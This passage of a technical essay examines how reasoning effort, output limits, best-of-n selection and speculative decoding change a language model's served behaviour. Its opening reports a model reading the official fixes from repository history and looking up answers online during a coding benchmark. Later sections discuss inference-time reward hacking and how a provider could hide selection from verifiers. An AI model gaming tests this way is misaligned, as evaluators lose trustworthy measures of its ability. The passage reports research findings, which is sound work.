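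The extra work can include looking for shortcuts. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 44 software repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where each project's stored history could reveal the official fix. The model read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the success rate was 59.1% at both levels, although at extra-high effort the model still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks. Some other models still did better at higher effort in the corrected test. For example, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max.

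The evidence on safety-relevant behaviour is mixed, and most of it comes from small tests:

- *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b gave fewer biased answers at medium effort than at low. At low effort, more than half of its answers had no reasoning at all.
- In *PerspectiveGap* (2026), models wrote instructions for teams of agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked distracting information into those instructions in 23.3% of cases at low effort and 40.0% at high, but there were only 30 scenarios.
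- *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared reasoning with no reasoning. Reasoning made a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 less likely to refuse AI research tasks, and had no significant effect on Sonnet 4.5. In some of the Opus reasoning, the model considered refusing and then concluded that it was overthinking the matter.
- *RT-Safe* (2026) tested models on routes through an environment that kept changing while the model reasoned. For the model it lists as Sol, the collision figure was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at the higher setting.

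The Opus result resembles the second negotiating agent, whose reasoning leads it to abandon caution. Reasoning also takes time in *RT-Safe*, so a better decision can arrive too late.

A safety score applies to the effort level at which it was measured. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model's August update, gives safety results at the lowest effort, because most usage occurs there, and capability results at the maximum. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the two sets of results describe different policies, so the safety scores don't show how the model behaves at the effort level where it is most capable.

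### When a limit cuts reasoning short

A budget like Qwen3's stops only the reasoning, and the model then answers from whatever it has written so far. The original sum doesn't include these unfinished texts, so even a simple cutoff can produce behaviour that we couldn't predict from the model's answers without the cutoff.

A model can reach its limit on total output before it gives an answer. OpenAI's interface marks such a response as incomplete, and the caller may pay for the reasoning without receiving any visible text. Anthropic warns that this is more likely at high effort and above, because reasoning and answer share one limit. In Moon's preliminary tests, repeated requests for one mathematics problem produced both wrong answers that used few tokens and long attempts that ran out of tokens. In *Argo-Bench*, all 65 runs that filled the context window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has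 a shorter window than the other models. It scored lower at high effort (24.4) than at medium (26.3).

Suppose the negotiating agent needs 300 tokens to check only the price and 3,000 to work through the terms, and the output limit is 2,000. Every run that works through the terms is cut off before it produces an answer, and the agent does nothing. At low effort, the agent accepts 72% of offers and does nothing for 10%. At high effort, it accepts 16% and does nothing for 80%. At both levels, 80% of the answers are acceptances, because all the answers come from runs that check only the price. A counterpart who counted only the answers would conclude that effort had no effect.

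In the SWE-Bench Pro tests, a correct solution that cost more than $5 counted as a failure, which puts higher effort settings at a disadvantage. An accuracy figure for an effort level therefore also depends on the test's token, time and cost limits.

### The Claude Code default

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

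- From March 4 to April 7, the default effort was medium instead of high. Anthropic had lowered it because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear it once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program went on clearing it at every later turn.
- From April 16 to April 20, a new instruction in the system prompt limited the length of the model's messages. In one later evaluation, Anthropic measured a 3% drop from this change.

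Anthropic reported that its API, the interface that developers call directly, was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that the weights did not change. In the sum, the first change altered e. The bug altered x, the context, by removing old reasoning from it, and the new instruction altered x by adding a rule.

The effort change is the clearest test of whether the same model always has the same policy. Claude Code sends its default effort value to the API, so when the default changed on March 4, users who had never touched the setting got a different policy from the same weights. Anthropic's tests before the change had found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays at medium effort. Even without the complaints about quality, the shorter delays show that the distribution of outputs had changed.

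It is harder to establish how much the lower effort harmed users' work. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching code first towards editing it straight away. Lower effort could explain that shift, but so could the loss of Claude's earlier reasoning. Of the three changes, only the new effort default was active from March 4 to March 25, so sessions from those weeks would give the best evidence of its effect.

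The first change did not alter the policy for anyone who had explicitly chosen high effort. The claim that the same model means the same policy therefore holds only if the effort, context and sampler are also the same. Anthropic announced the new default in the program, but most users kept it.

The default effort level can also change when a developer upgrades to a new model. It is high for Claude Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5. A model's name doesn't always identify its weights. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex kept the July version under the same name.

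## Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection acts after the model has written complete outputs, whereas temperature, masks and reasoning effort act during writing. The software draws n outputs, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer may be a program, such as a set of software tests, or a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. Selection can change the served policy a great deal even though the weights and the sampler stay the same.

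### The distribution of the winner

Suppose the negotiating agent draws four answers to each offer, and its scorer ranks refusals highest, then counteroffers, then acceptances. The agent accepts only if all four draws are acceptances, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.130. The probability that none of the four draws is a refusal is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so the agent refuses with probability 0.344, even though each draw has only a 10% chance of being a refusal. It counters with probability 0.656 − 0.130 = 0.526.

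Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, then

probability of returning y = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

This formula depends only on the ranking of the outputs, so doubling every score has no effect. Under best-of-n, every output that the sampler can produce also keeps some probability, though it can become very small. With n = 16, the agent refuses 81% of offers and accepts about one in 3,500.

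F and F⁻ describe a single draw after temperature, truncation and any other settings have been applied. At temperature 0, the candidates are identical apart from numerical differences between runs, so there is almost nothing to select from.

### The KL formula

Many papers state that the KL divergence of best-of-n from a single draw is ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 4 this is 0.64. A direct calculation for the negotiating agent gives a smaller number:

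0.130 ln(0.130/0.6) + 0.526 ln(0.526/0.3) + 0.344 ln(0.344/0.1) ≈ 0.52

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality. To see why, lay the possible outputs end to end on a line from 0 to 1, worst first, and give each a length equal to its probability. Accept covers 0 to 0.6, counter 0.6 to 0.9 and refuse 0.9 to 1. Drawing one output is like picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. That point lies below v with probability vⁿ, so its density is nvⁿ⁻¹, whereas a single random point has density 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between these two distributions of points is

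∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ ln(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n − (n−1)/n

An observer sees which output's segment the point landed in, but not where in that segment. Throwing away information can't increase KL divergence, so the divergence between the output distributions is at most the divergence between the point distributions.

The bound is tight when each segment is so short that the density hardly changes along it. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 4 and δ equal to one in a million, the gap is at most 0.000024. Any particular long text usually has a probability far below one in a million, so the formula can be almost exact for long texts.

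The divergence also depends on whether the scorer gives different texts different scores. If it scores only the action and ties are broken at random, all refusals count as one outcome, and the divergence between complete texts is still 0.52 however long they are. In the extreme case of a pass-or-fail test that half of all draws pass, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For the negotiating agent at n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 and the true value is 2.30. Beirami and colleagues found a similar gap with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. For prompts with predictable answers, such as the capital of France, the formula already noticeably overestimated the divergence at n of about 20.

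*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treated the formula as exact in experiments with n up to 60,000, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses it to measure how hard best-of-n optimises. The formula can only overstate how far the policy has moved, so any error makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. The error is probably small for most open-ended prompts, but an agent with few actions to choose from needs the direct calculation.

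### Win rate

If there are no ties, the output that best-of-n selects scores higher than a single fresh draw with probability n/(n+1), or 0.8 for n = 4. This is because each of the n + 1 outputs, counting the n candidates and the fresh draw, is equally likely to have the highest score.

Ties lower this figure. If a tie counts as half a win, a counteroffer scores 0.6 + 0.3/2 = 0.75 on average against a fresh draw, an acceptance scores 0.3, and a refusal scores 0.95. The win rate of best-of-4 is then 0.130 × 0.3 + 0.526 × 0.75 + 0.344 × 0.95 = 0.76. As n grows, the win rate approaches 0.95 instead of 1, because the fresh draw is sometimes a refusal too.

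By the same reasoning, the best of n draws beats the best of m with odds of n to m when there are no ties. Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of the odds of winning, so each doubling of n adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proves that keeping the best of an agent's k independent attempts makes its Elo rating grow linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. These win rates all assume that the scorer's ranking, which is used to select the best draw, also determines the winner.

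### Scorers, ties and votes

A provider that discloses n but not the scorer reveals very little about how the agent will behave. If the scorer's ranking were reversed, the agent under best-of-4 would accept 97% of offers and refuse one in 10,000.

Small details of the scorer can also change which candidate is selected. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the documentation of an interface for older models, describes a setting called best_of. It generates up to 20 candidates on OpenAI's servers and returns the one with the highest log-probability per token. Suppose one candidate is an acceptance of two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another is a refusal of ten tokens with probability 0.8 each. The setting would return the refusal, which has the higher average log-probability per token. A rule based on total log-probability, which is closer to sequence-level sharpening, would return the acceptance,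 because its total probability is 0.25 and the refusal's is 0.11.

The tie rule can matter just as much. If a scorer checks only whether the agent has avoided accepting, counteroffers and refusals tie. Under best-of-4, the agent still accepts 13% of the time. It refuses 22% of offers if the software breaks ties at random, 11% if it favours counteroffers, and 34% if it favours refusals.

Some rules don't simply pick the candidate with the highest score. The table applies several of them to four draws from the negotiating agent. Where a rule needs scores, refuse gets 2, counter gets 1 and accept gets 0.

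| Rule | accept | counter | refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 0.713 | 0.248 | 0.039 |
| Soft best-of-4, λ = 1 | 0.380 | 0.396 | 0.224 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.130 | 0.526 | 0.344 |

Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). It approaches a random choice as λ goes to zero and ordinary best-of-n as λ grows (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for a fixed λ, more draws bring the output distribution closer to the base distribution reweighted by e^(λ × score), with an error that shrinks like 1/n. For the agent, the probabilities approach 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343 as n grows, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it would end up always refusing. Unlike in ordinary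 best-of-n, the size of the scores matters, so doubling them all changes the policy.

Majority voting needs no scorer. It favours actions that are already probable under the model, and as the number of draws grows it converges on the most probable one. With two draws it has no effect, because the votes either agree or tie, and breaking ties at random gives the same distribution over actions as a single draw.

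Voting needs a rule for which outputs count as the same. The agent described earlier opens with "Deal" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "Unfortunately" 30%. With many samples, it would refuse if the vote were on the action but accept if the vote were on the exact opening word. *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for knowledge, notes that voting suits answers such as names and numbers but not open-ended text, where no two answers match. It suggests having a model read all the candidates and write a new answer, which may not be any of the n draws.

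The name "best-of-n" does not reliably indicate how an answer is selected. *StarOR* (2026), for example, uses it for a baseline that takes a vote, running each candidate program and picking the answer most of them agree on.

Another variant keeps drawing until an output reaches a threshold score, much like the rejection sampling used for format constraints. If the agent redraws until it gets something other than an acceptance, it counters 75% of the time and refuses 25%, after 2.5 draws on average. Unlike best-of-n, this makes acceptance impossible.

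Random choice is the only one of the four rules in the table that preserves the distribution for every model and every n. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. Always returning the third draw would also preserve the distribution, because the choice ignores what the candidates contain. Returning whichever draw finishes first would shift the distribution toward short outputs, since they tend to finish sooner.

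### Gains

Selection is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several selection rules for an agent that answers hard questions by searching documents. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The grounding score measures how well the documents support an answer. In the last row, a question counts as solved if any candidate was correct.

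| Rule | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.9 | 58.9 | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| Highest confidence score | 58.9 | 60.2 | 61.5 | 60.7 |
| Highest grounding score | 58.9 | 63.3 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Vote weighted by grounding score | 58.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| Perfect selection | 58.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 86.7 |

Majority voting gained nothing at n = 2, as expected, because two different answers tie. At n = 8, selecting by confidence score gained less than two points, while perfect selection gained almost 28, so the scorer limited the gains much more than a shortage of correct answers did. Weighted voting beat picking the top-scored answer because one overrated answer can't decide the result alone.

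Voting can also work for programs if one groups the programs by what they do. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample, and two existing selection methods raised this to 48.1% and 52.7%. The paper's method, which runs the programs and votes on their behaviour, matched or beat the better of the two. It ran the programs on the benchmark's test inputs, which a developer with a new problem would not have.

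An agent can use best-of-n selection for each action or only for the finished attempt. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested majority voting at every step of web-browsing tasks. On one benchmark, the success rate rose from 38.8% with one candidate to 43.2% with ten, then fell 0.2 points with twenty. On another benchmark, it fell from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

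Selecting the best finished attempt has limits, even when a program can score every one. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the best result from many independent agents soon stopped improving. With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 individual agents on 10 of 12 long tasks.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenDeepThink* that without such a program, choosing the best candidate becomes the bottleneck. They had a model compare candidates in pairs, discard the worst quarter and revise most of the rest. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating on competitive programming problems by 405 Elo points, though part of the gain came from revision rather than selection.

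### When the scorer is wrong

A larger n makes rare scoring errors matter more. Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs are bad but get the highest scores. The agent returns one of them 4% of the time with n = 4, 47% with n = 64 and more than 99% with n = 512. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

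Gao and colleagues measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones on its labels. As n rose, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. The curve was close to d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

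More recent work shows similar losses on problems with definite answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to select among the answers of a three-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Benchmark | Peak accuracy (%) | Accuracy at n = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 |

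Their remedy subtracts a penalty for answers unlike those the model typically gives. On GSM8K, it raised peak accuracy to 82.6% and accuracy at n = 512 to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, using the penalty without the reward model gave 22.1% at n = 512, so the reward model lowered accuracy on balance there.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n with an imperfect scorer can get worse when n is too large. They also designed a selection rule that avoids this by limiting how far it departs from the base policy.

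*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found the problem to be rare. It tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all the failures were in code generation. But each prompt had only 32 candidates, far fewer than the 512 at which Yu and colleagues measured their losses. A separate test used 256 answers per mathematics problem. Accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount when the reward models saw both question and answer, but when one of them saw only the answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by six points.

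The theory in *Whether or Where?* explains why results differ so much between scorers. If the scorer's errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, selection keeps helping as n grows. If large errors are more common than that but their frequency still falls off exponentially, the gains level off, and the selected output stays better on average than a random draw. If extreme errors are more common still, very high scores eventually tell us almost nothing about quality, and the selected output is no better on average than a random draw. If the errors are largest for bad outputs, the selected output can be worse than a random draw. A scorer's average accuracy can't distinguish these cases because selection depends on the errors among the highest scores. With n = 64, the selected output comes from the top 1% of scores almost half of the time.

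Training the scorer on more data helps, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested n up to 8,192. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For their smallest model, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to the data fitted much worse.

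### Faithful candidates, selected output

Every candidate in best-of-n is a genuine draw from the sampler. Suppose a provider claims to return single draws from the negotiating agent but secretly runs best-of-4. It draws four answers with seeds 1 to 4 and returns the refusal from seed 3, along with that seed. A verifier who re-runs the model with seed 3 gets the same tokens. The log-probabilities are also correct, because a single draw is a refusal 10% of the time, even though the agent refuses 34% of offers with best-of-4.

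The provider biases the result by choosing which seed to report, and the returned tokens don't show that it discarded three other answers. A cryptographic proof that the provider computed and sampled every token correctly wouldn't reveal this either, unless the proof also covered the number of attempts and the provider had to fix that number by a rule in advance. Selection is still possible when the provider streams the answer, because it can choose an answer first and then send it one token at a time.

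Selection can also happen without intent to deceive. If the software retries whenever an answer takes too long, it discards long answers more often than short ones, and every answer it returns would still pass the verifier's check.

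## Speculative decoding and its exactness proof

Speculative decoding, like best-of-n, produces tokens that never reach the final output, but its purpose is speed, and in its original form it leaves the probability of every output unchanged. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large target model checks all the guesses at once.

### Why checking is faster than writing

When a model generates one token for a single user, the hardware spends more time reading the model's weights from memory than doing the arithmetic. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, observed that scoring several tokens in parallel takes about as long as generating one, because the hardware reads the weights only once either way. Each token a model generates depends on the one before, so the model can score its next four tokens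 in parallel only if another model has guessed them first.

Many tokens are easy to guess, such as the end of a common phrase or a routine line of code. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) independently developed the same method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. In one of their examples, the target model ran only nine times to produce a 38-token sentence.

### The algorithm

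Let p be the target model's distribution at some position and q the draft model's. One round works as follows:

1. The draft model writes K tokens one after another, and the software stores the distribution q behind each.
2. The target model computes p for all K positions in one pass, and also for the position after them.
3. Starting from the first drafted token, the software keeps each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Papers call this accepting the token, which has nothing to do with the agent's action "accept".
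4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1.
5. If the software keeps all K tokens, it draws one more from the p that the target model has already computed for the next position.

Each round therefore yields between 1 and K + 1 tokens for a single run of the target model.

Suppose the target model gives accept, counter and refuse its usual probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while a more cautious draft model gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The software always keeps a drafted "accept" or "counter", because the target model's probability for each is at least as high as the draft model's. It keeps a drafted "refuse" with probability 0.1/0.4, or one quarter.

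| | accept | counter | refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model, q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Drafted and kept | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Added by replacement | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The software rejects 30% of drafts, all of them refusals. The difference p − q is positive only for "accept", so every replacement is "accept". The output therefore has exactly the target model's probabilities.

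### The proof

A token y can reach the output in two ways. In the first, the draft model proposes y and the software keeps it, which has probability

q(y) · min(1, p(y)/q(y)) = min(p(y), q(y))

In the second, the software rejects whatever the draft model proposed and draws y as the replacement. The probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p(u), q(u)). Since p sums to 1, this equals Σ max(0, p(u) − q(u)), which is also the number that rescales the replacement distribution. The two cancel, so the second route has probability max(0, p(y) − q(y)). Adding the two routes gives

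min(p(y), q(y)) + max(0, p(y) − q(y)) = p(y)

This result extends to sequences because the software uses only probabilities conditioned on text that is in the output. For example, the target model computes p for the third drafted token given the first two, and the software uses that p only if it has kept both. Given any text so far, the next token therefore has distribution p, whether it is a kept draft, a replacement or the extra token at the end of a round. By the product rule, every complete output has the same probability as under ordinary sampling, and so does every trajectory of an agent.

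Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove the sequence version formally in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*. They also show that the expected number of rejections equals the expected total variation distance between the two models, summed over positions. In the example that distance is 0.3, which matches the 30% of drafts that the software rejects.

### What the proof assumes

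The software must use the correct p and q. Suppose the draft model runs at temperature 0 and so always proposes "refuse", but the software still records q as 0.4. It keeps a quarter of these drafts and replaces the rest with "accept", so the agent accepts 75% of offers, refuses 25% and never makes a counteroffer. With the correct value, q = 1 for "refuse", the software keeps 10% of the drafts and splits the other 90% between "accept" and "counter" in the ratio 2 to 1, so the probabilities of "accept", "counter" and "refuse" are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

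The random draws must be independent. Suppose the software picks the drafted token with a random number u between 0 and 1, where u below 0.3 means accept, u from 0.3 to 0.6 means counter, and anything higher means refuse. If it reuses u for the test, it keeps a drafted refusal only when u is below 0.25. But u is above 0.6 whenever the draft is a refusal, so the agent would never refuse and would accept 70% of offers.

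The software must also apply the target model's sampling settings before the test. Leviathan and colleagues handle temperature, top-k and top-p by treating p as the distribution after these steps. With top-p 0.8, p is 0.667, 0.333 and 0, so the software never keeps a refusal. If it ran the test on the base distribution instead, the agent would refuse 10% of offers despite the top-p setting. The draft model can use different settings from the target model, as long as q is the distribution it actually sampled from.

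### What a bad draft model costs

None of the steps in the proof requires q to resemble p. A poor draft model leads to more rejections, and the replacements correct for them. The probability of keeping a token is

α = Σ min(p(u), q(u)) = 1 − TV(p, q)

If α is the same at every position and a step of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a target step, Leviathan and colleagues show that decoding becomes faster by a factor of

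(1 − α^(K+1)) / ((1 − α)(Kc + 1))

With K = 4 and c = 0.05, an α of 0.7 makes decoding 2.3 times as fast. A draft model that always proposes "refuse" has an α of 0.1, which makes decoding about 7% slower than it would be without a draft model. Even a crude draft model can help if it takes almost no time to run. On a translation task, Leviathan and colleagues used a table of which word tends to follow which as the draft model. Its α was about 0.2, and decoding was still 1.25 times as fast.

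Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using a four-billion-parameter draft model. Decoding became 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast. The score on a programming benchmark was 47.0% with speculation and 45.1% without, a gap that would amount to three of the benchmark's 164 problems.

Speculative decoding gives smaller speedups on laptops. In *Lossless but Not Free*, Chordiya (2026) tested five combinations of draft and target models on a laptop. Three ran slower than ordinary decoding, and the best was 1.61 times as fast. Chordiya also compared token frequencies in samples of about 9,200 tokens from each method and found no detectable difference (p = 0.976). Because this test pools tokens from all prompts, it would miss any change that left the overall frequencies the same. The result is therefore better evidence that the code has no major bug than that the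 two methods have the same output distribution, a claim that rests on the proof.

### Faster variants that stay exact

Yin and colleagues prove that no other rule for keeping and replacing single drafts can preserve the target distribution with fewer rejections. Any further gain in speed has to come from drafts that are better or take less compute, from using several drafts at once, or from giving up exactness.

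*Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws several candidates for each position. If the software rejects the first candidate, it tests the second against the replacement distribution instead of p, and so on. In the negotiating example, a rejected refusal leaves only "accept" in the replacement distribution. The second candidate is "accept" 30% of the time, so the probability of keeping one of the two rises from 0.70 to 0.79, or to 0.85 if the draft model can't propose the same token twice. The output probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in both cases.

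This method differs from best-of-n because it switches to the replacement distribution. If the software tested both candidates against the original p, and replaced them with "accept" only after rejecting both, the probabilities would be 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13. At temperature 1, Yang and colleagues' method made a 33-billion-parameter model 2.17 times as fast on a set of instructions, compared with 1.73 times for ordinary speculative decoding.

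Recent exact methods mostly reduce the time spent waiting. In ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model is idle while the target model checks its guesses. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (Kumar, Dao and May, 2026), the draft model uses this time to predict the likely results of the check and prepare the next draft for each. The system was on average 30% faster than the strongest speculative baselines. *LOOPSPEC* (Cho, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is designed for models that pass each token through the same layers many times. It takes a first guess from an early pass and sometimes a second from a later pass, and tests the second against the replacement distribution, as Yang and colleagues do. The largest speedup was 6.83x. The exactness proof still applies to both methods because it doesn't depend on where or when the drafts are produced.

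### Rules that give up exactness

Other methods keep drafted tokens that the exact rule would reject. Yin and colleagues show that, for one token, the probability of rejection plus the smallest achievable total variation distance from the target equals TV(p, q). Each percentage point cut from the exact rule's rejection probability therefore adds at least one percentage point to that distance.

Leviathan and colleagues describe a relaxed rule of this kind in an appendix. It multiplies q by a lenience factor l before the test, so the software keeps x with probability min(1, p(x)/(l·q(x))). With l = 0.5, it keeps half of the drafted refusals instead of a quarter, so the agent refuses 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of offers, twice the previous rate. The software replaces the other half of the drafted refusals with acceptances, and the final probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An observer would need about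 97 decisions on average to get 100-to-1 evidence of the change.

The table applies several rules to the same two models:

| Rule | Drafts kept | accept | counter | refuse | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lenience, l = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Even mixture of p and q | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Typical acceptance, all three tokens allowed | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
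| Judge that approves "refuse" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Unverified draft | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Lenience guarantees that no token becomes more than 1/l times as probable as under the target model. It sets no lower limit, so a token to which the draft model assigns little probability can become much rarer. On a translation task, a lenience factor of 0.5 raised the speedup from 2.5 to 3.1. *Hibana* (2026), a system for running agents on personal devices, uses an equivalent formula but applies it only to tokens that the target model already ranks highly. It acknowledges that the rule changes the output distribution.

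A mixture rule tests drafted tokens against a weighted average of p and q, and the output follows that average. *DIVERSED* (2026) trains a network to choose the weight from the context, so the distortion varies from token to token.

Typical acceptance keeps any drafted token that passes a truncation test under the target model, such as a minimum probability. The target model then decides only which tokens are allowed. The odds between them come from the draft model, as *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows. Earlier evaluations had made such rules look harmless by comparing them with a target model that used no truncation, although truncation itself improves accuracy on these tasks. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* gave the target model the same truncation and tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with EAGLE-3, a widely used drafting system:

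| Benchmark | Same truncation, exact rule (%) | Typical acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 76.1 | 69.8 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| INCLUDE (multilingual questions) | 36.7 | 27.9 |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 86.3 | 81.4 |

The probability of a correct answer can differ between two output distributions by at most their total variation distance. Ignoring sampling error, a gap of 6.3 points on MATH therefore means that the two distributions are at least 0.063 apart on average across problems. The distance could be much larger, since accuracy misses many differences in behaviour.

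Judge-based acceptance trains a classifier to decide whether a draft that the exact rule would reject is good enough to keep. If the judge accepts "refuse" in the example, the agent gets the draft model's distribution; otherwise it gets the target's, so how far the policy differs from the target model's depends on the judge's training. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* trained judges on different mixtures of mathematics and programming problems. Average accuracy on tool calls was 88% with a judge trained mostly on mathematics and 63% with one trained mostly on programming. On MATH, one judge beat the exact rule over a wide range of settings, although the resulting policy was still not the target model's.

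An unverified draft is the small model's output, and an implementation can emit one by accident. Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, found an implementation that draws the extra token at the end of a round from the draft model instead of the target. With the two models above, that token would be a refusal 40% of the time instead of 10%.

*Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement of relaxed rules, comparing five of them with the exact rule across twelve pairs of models and six benchmarks. At their loosest settings, the relaxed rules accepted more tokens, so each round produced 1.34 times as many on average. But the outputs were also 1.54 times as long on average, which cancelled most of the gain. The median output was 1.08 times as long, so a minority of combinations account for much of the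 average. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations that had a correct answer to check.

The damage depended heavily on the rule. The average loss was half a percentage point for one rule that stays close to the target model and 21 points for another. For four of the five rules, the tokens kept only by the relaxed rule had a median probability of 1% to 9% under the target model. For a reasoning model, most of the extra text was reasoning, and some runs reached the token limit before producing an answer.

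All of these papers publish their rules, but a client who receives only text can't tell which rule a provider uses. The provider's choice might not appear in the engine's settings either. Wang and colleagues used vLLM 0.26.0, which offers no relaxed rules, so they had to modify its code for each one.

### Exactness in inference engines

An engine can implement the exact rule and still feed it the wrong probabilities. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines the components that apply penalties, masks and length limits to the scores. In ordinary decoding, such a component receives the text written so far. During speculation, it must receive the text up to each drafted position, including earlier drafted tokens but not later ones. The engine must also undo any change to the component's stored state when it rejects a draft.

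Ding and colleagues confirmed violations of both requirements in released software. In llama-cpp-python, a minimum-length rule counted unverified drafts as finished text, so it could let the model stop too early. In Transformers, a widely used library, components updated their memory for drafts that the engine later rejected. For one prompt, chosen in a pilot study, speculation changed the probability of a particular first-token event by at least 60 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Because the prompt was chosen this way, the result doesn't show how common such large changes are. On very small test models, repairs aimed at each cause reduced the differences on the tested events to at most one percentage point.

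This kind of fault makes the output depend on the draft model. Suppose the negotiating agent has a presence penalty of 0.5 and has not yet given any answer, so the penalty should have no effect. If the engine counts the drafted token as already written, it penalises whichever action the draft model proposes. The action probabilities then become 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06, even though the acceptance formula is correct.

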